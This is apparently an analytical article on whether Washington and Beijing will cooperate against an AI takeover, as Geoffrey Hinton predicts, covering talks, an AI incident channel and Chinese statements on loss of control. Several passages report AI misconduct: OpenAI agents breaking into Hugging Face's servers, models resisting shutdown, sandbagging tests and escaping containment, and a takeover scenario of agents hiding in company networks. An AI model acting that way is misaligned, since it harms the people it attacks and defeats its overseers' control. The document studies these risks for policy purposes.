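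His co-authors are harder to classify. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Schmidt was among the technology leaders who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's view of AI as a race with China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But six months after Biden left office, Schmidt joined Hinton in the meeting with Shanghai's party secretary.

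In his September 2026 essay, Amodei still wanted to deny China the best chips, but he added that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". Roytburg reports that on 23 September Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global system for raising the alarm.

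The first step is well chosen because viruses are one of the few subjects on which Hinton also expects rivals to agree. It is also modest because an international convention already bans biological weapons, however people make them. The verification in the second step is the hard part, and by ordering the steps this way, Amodei at least admits that it has to come before anything more ambitious.

It is unclear whether a country can put pressure on a rival and seek its help at the same time. The United States did both with the Soviet Union, and Ronald Reagan built up American forces before signing the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. But the Soviet Union had missiles of its own to trade away. China would be accepting limits on AI while chip controls kept it behind, and Amodei has given it little reason to agree apart from the danger of AI takeover. That danger might be enough if Hinton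 is right about how much the Chinese Communist Party fears losing power. If he is wrong, Washington may have to offer chips, which is what hawks fear.

### The security case for talking

Several people who have dealt with China for the US government defend talks without claiming that China is trustworthy. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". At an event that Chow covered in July 2026, she said it lets Americans see where China is going with AI, where it has succeeded or failed, and where it is vulnerable. Without talks, she said, Americans would find it harder to understand China's weakness, "much less how to exploit it".

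Some hawks fear that China will use the talks to gather intelligence. A shrewd reply is that the United States can do the same, but Chinese hawks suspect exactly that, which gives Chinese experts a good reason to keep quiet. If both sides mainly look for weaknesses, the talks could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but they are unlikely to produce the shared research that Hinton wants.

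R. David Edelman, who worked on technology and security in the Obama White House, focuses more on accidental conflict. On a Brookings podcast in July 2026, he said that anxiety about AI and national security seems to unite the two countries, and that the aim was to find ways to reduce the risk of unintended conflict. That goal is narrower than preventing a takeover, but the two countries could also use a communication channel built for it to warn each other about a rogue AI.

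A senior official described to DefenseScoop (2024) an unofficial US–China discussion of acceptable error rates in military AI. A Chinese participant suggested 75% safety. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four chance of an accident, he asked what the loss would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. The official still valued the talks because no military wants a weapon to do something unintended. People who plan for war with each other are making Hinton's argument on a small scale.

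Hinton has said little that directly answers the hawks' objections. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity site, reports second-hand that he accuses the United States of neglecting regulation to compete with China. According to Constantin, in October 2026 he called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" who understands "almost nothing" about AI. The remark will not have won him much support in the administration, whose cooperation his plan eventually needs. He also said of AI that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance", and Brose says much the same about losing the lead to China.

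The letter that Hinton signed that month is a more useful answer. Constantin reports that the signatories want a new global organisation to decide how developers must contain models with hacking abilities, and to keep a record of failures. A hawk could support the record without trusting China, because American companies would learn from Chinese failures too. But China would have to report them, and Hinton has not explained what other countries should do if it doesn't.

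## What Washington and Beijing have said and done

Hinton predicts that the American and Chinese governments will work together against an AI takeover. By December 2026 they had begun a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had promised to slow AI development.

### Hinton's view of the two governments

Hinton praised China's leaders on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in January 2026 for their concern about job losses. According to *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of the interview with quotations, he said that "the Chinese leadership is worried about the people who will be unemployed" because it considers them its responsibility, whereas American companies treat the workers they dismiss as the government's problem. He also made his usual argument about takeover. But a government can look after the unemployed and still lose control of a superintelligence,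 so his praise is little evidence of which country is better prepared for that.

In November Hinton seems to have gone further, saying that China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does. 观察者网 used the remark as the headline for its translation of the *Firing Line* interview, and 网易's *“AI教父”杰弗里·辛顿* (2026) attributes it to him by name. A translated headline is weak evidence of his exact words, and Chinese outlets had an obvious reason to choose that sentence, but it is consistent with what he told Jon Stewart after his visit to Shanghai.

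Hinton also said on the programme that he thinks Washington is slow because the government's advisers are mostly the owners of AI companies, who tell it not to hold them back. That fairly describes part of the industry, but the advice is less uniform than he suggests. According to Roytburg, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the United Nations Security Council in September for shared international rules.

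Hinton spoke more favorably of American politicians in October. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), or "Hinton's latest interview", reports that a closed briefing for senators had left him slightly more optimistic. He liked the idea that AI companies should have to prove a product safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. But he added that the senators who came were already more worried than most and were not typical of Congress. He does not seem to have been as cautious about the officials he met in Shanghai.

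In December 2025 Hinton said he did not expect the United States to cooperate while Donald Trump is in power, and the record up to then supported him.

### One round of talks in Geneva

In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI safety summit in Britain. The declaration called international cooperation the best way to address many AI risks. Later that month, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California that their governments should discuss AI.

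American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That August the two sides spoke of a second round, but it never took place.

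The most concrete result of that year came in Lima on 16 November, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted to hand that decision to AI. The statement set no rules for AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead the president or general who formally decides. Hinton's argument about the off switch applies here too, because a persuasive AI could still influence the person who controls the weapons. Biden left office two months later and the talks lapsed.

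### The American turn to winning the race

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The next day, Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI, a Californian research institute that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, includes the remark in its collection of Chinese statements.

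Vice President JD Vance stated the new American view at a summit in Paris on 11 February. In a clip broadcast by PBS's Firing Line (2025), he said that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The declaration dealt mostly with making AI inclusive and sustainable, so a country's decision to sign or not is weak evidence of whether it feared an AI takeover.

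The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, three days before Hinton spoke in Shanghai. The plan describes a race for global dominance and calls for American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also recommends research on how to interpret and control AI systems, which is close to what Hinton asks for, but for a different reason. The plan cites the concern that armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

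In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. So the administration still wanted other countries' help with biological weapons, a danger on which Hinton also expects rivals to cooperate.

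### The return to talks in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI again. Two months later Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He wanted countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and asked for new laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, according to MIRI.

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization the same month. It has 29 member countries, and Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy is among them. In DigiChina's expert forum on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called the organisation a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She added that China's earlier attempts at such bodies had not been very successful.

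Hinton had hoped that European countries might begin working with China and that the United States would join later. This organisation is a poor match for that hope because its members mainly want access to AI, which a country can gain without doing anything to prevent a takeover.

The new dialogue began in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and that the proposal did not include chip export controls. In April, Bessent had attacked Bernie Sanders for inviting Chinese researchers to discuss AI safety.

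The setting had changed since Geneva. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the exchange within consultations on trade and the economy, which it calls candid and constructive. Trade officials probably have more influence with both presidents than the diplomats who met in 2024 had. But they also handle tariffs, so it will be hard to keep AI safety out of the bargaining.

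Four days later Trump and Xi met at the White House. Kelly and colleagues wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. This agreement goes further than the first reports suggested, though it is not a treaty.

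*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed on the name "super intelligence". The Trump administration prefers this term for AI in general, while Hinton uses it for something much narrower. A dialogue on "super intelligence" could therefore be entirely about chatbots and hacking tools.

Bessent described the plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. He expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was to join Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for their third meeting of the year, during a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes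 him as saying that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Public reports do not make clear what the November round produced. In October, experts met at the Brookings Institution to discuss practical steps for the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced another discussion for 23 November on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel.

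### What the incident channel could do

Bessent wants a channel through which each side can promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company's servers instead of Hugging Face's, Chinese security officials would have seen an attack from American computers and might well have blamed the American government. A quick message from Washington could have prevented a dangerous response, as the 1963 hotline was meant to do in a nuclear crisis.

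But Washington could not have sent that message until OpenAI told it what was happening, and OpenAI did not understand the attack for days. Governments can't warn each other about an incident before companies report it to them. The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident, and AI incidents are harder to recognise than missile launches. If an AI agent takes a few passwords it doesn't need, that might be a minor fault or the start of something much worse.

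The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. A country that had hacked its rival on purpose could blame a rogue AI agent, and a country that admitted a real accident would reveal what its models can do. Both problems get smaller if the two sides first use the channel to report minor incidents, when less is at stake. Otherwise, they will have to judge each other's honesty for the first time during an emergency.

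The attack also led to some unplanned cooperation. Roytburg reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team could not use closed American models to defend itself because their safeguards blocked the requests. The team instead used an open model from China against the American agents. One country's AI thus helped people contain the other's, though this doesn't show that the Chinese government would help in a crisis, since anyone can download such a model.

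### Which fear the talks address

Governments can fear a takeover by AI itself or misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, and they can also fear each other. Hinton's prediction concerns only takeover, so talks that dealt only with terrorists or accidental war would not confirm it. The steps Washington and Beijing have taken so far relate to all three fears to some extent.

| Step | Takeover | Misuse by third parties | Fear of the rival |
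|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Closes off one possible disaster | Little effect | Eases fear of an automated launch |
| Incident channel | Useful if someone notices the rogue AI in time | Useful for tracing or stopping an attack | Keeps an accident from looking like an attack |
| Exchanging ways to test models | Useful if the tests look for attempts to escape control | Useful for finding hacking or weapons skills | Little effect |
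| Keeping human judgement in command | Closest to Hinton's concern, but so far only a principle | Little effect | Some reassurance about weapons |

Fear of the rival is the easiest fear to find in officials' statements. Bessent wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the alerts he proposed in September were for incidents that affect national security. A week before the Washington summit, PBS News published *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), whose full title adds that the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

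Worry about misuse probably did more than worry about AI takeover to bring the two governments back to talks. In May they agreed to talk, a month after Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking abilities. Hinton has said that countries will not cooperate on cyberattacks, but the first alert is most likely to be about a cyberattack by an AI agent.

Nothing published about the talks rules out takeover as a subject, and some of the planned work would help prevent one. An AI beginning to escape control might first be noticed through an incident, as OpenAI's agents were. The channel would help less against the kind of takeover Ajeya Cotra describes, in which agents hide inside a company's computers for a long time, because the people who would have to send the alert would not know that anything was wrong.

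The exchange on testing comes closest to Hinton's plan for sharing safety methods. But Bucknall and colleagues rated such tests harder for rivals to share than common definitions and standards. The two governments could instead begin by defining an incident, which they need to do for the channel anyway.

### Whether China's leaders fear loss of control

Xi Jinping's July speech is the best evidence that Chinese leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's forum that he had already given a warning in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies. But July was the first time he is known to have applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI specifically, and he did so in public. Xi's words guide thousands of Chinese officials, so he is unlikely to have used the phrase carelessly.

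Officials below him have been more explicit. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to press a stop button at critical moments. In September 2026 TC260, the main Chinese standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote that AI was showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, which might exceed what people can foresee and control. According to MIRI, TC260 also covered reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of containment.

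The TC260 text is very close to Hinton's argument, closer than anything in Xi's speech. It describes specific behaviour reported in real systems, so it is harder to dismiss as diplomatic language. But a standards body does not decide how China will deal with the United States, and the passage contains only a call for "attention and vigilance", with no limits.

MIRI is an advocate on this issue, and the title of its collection, *Promising Signals*, reflects that. In the official Chinese statements it includes, Xi, Zhang and TC260 refer directly to AI going beyond human control. Others, such as Premier Li Qiang, call only for global rules, which a government could want for many reasons. Some of the most alarming quotations come from scientists such as Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who advise the government but do not run it.

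Arcesati doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it. In Chinese policy, "controllability" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi spoke, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal published an essay that used a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. Arcesati takes this as a sign of China's distance from the Western debate about superintelligence.

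The essay may be closer to Hinton's view than she suggests, since he thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control. A party that worries about people gradually giving up their judgement to machines has a similar concern. It also has the motive he ascribes to it, because officials who defer to an AI on every decision have lost power whether or not the AI meant any harm.

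Arcesati sees one hint of a more technical worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thought the phrase's prominent place in the speech mattered, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end. Lu attributes the change partly to Beijing wanting other countries to see it as a credible leader now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. When those models lagged, Lu says, officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant.

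If Lu is right, China may become more cautious as it catches up, which would help Hinton's case and complicate the argument for keeping China behind. But a government that talks about safety to win respect abroad may not act on it. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the companies that build the underlying models.

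China's actions on open models will be better evidence of its concern about AI safety than another speech. Schaefer writes that Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI despite concerns about safety. She also expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Media reports have suggested restrictions on foreign access to Chinese models, but Arcesati says it is unclear whether officials fear unsafe models or the leakage of Chinese know-how. A rule that stopped Chinese people as well as foreigners from downloading a dangerous model would suggest that officials fear unsafe models.

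### Whether America's leaders fear it

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice.

Prosecutors can deter companies from carelessness and punish criminals who misuse AI, but they would be useless after a takeover because they cannot prosecute a system that nobody can stop. The Department of Justice therefore guards much better against misuse than against the takeover Hinton fears.

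Hours after Trump's post, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This did not match the hands-off position Trump had attributed to China. But Trump may have been partly right, because Beijing had condemned Dario Amodei's proposal for slower development and had not offered to slow its own. The two governments may share an interest in avoiding limits on AI as well as in avoiding a takeover.

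Bessent sounds quite different from the president. He talks of shared risks and human judgement, and he expects that managing new kinds of risk will become more necessary as the technology advances. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports him as saying that Trump directed the dialogue.

The administration's public posture and private diplomacy contradict each other less than they seem to, though Roytburg thinks they are not fully consistent. Trump objects to limits that might make the United States lose its lead, and a channel for warnings requires it to give up almost nothing. He can refuse every guardrail at home and still want to hear quickly if a Chinese system goes wrong. On that reading, the administration fears accidents and surprises, but nothing it has said shows that it fears losing power to its own AI.

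Hinton was too pessimistic about Trump in one respect. The American side proposed the alerts less than a year after Hinton had ruled out American cooperation under this president. That fits his general argument for cooperation better than the exception he made for Trump. But he could still prove right that the administration won't cooperate on anything more demanding, because it has agreed only to talk and to send warnings.

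The talks have also been slow relative to Hinton's timeline. Twenty-eight months passed between the meetings in Geneva and New York, and in October 2026 he thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. The new channel rests on an understanding between two presidents rather than a treaty, so either could abandon it in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.
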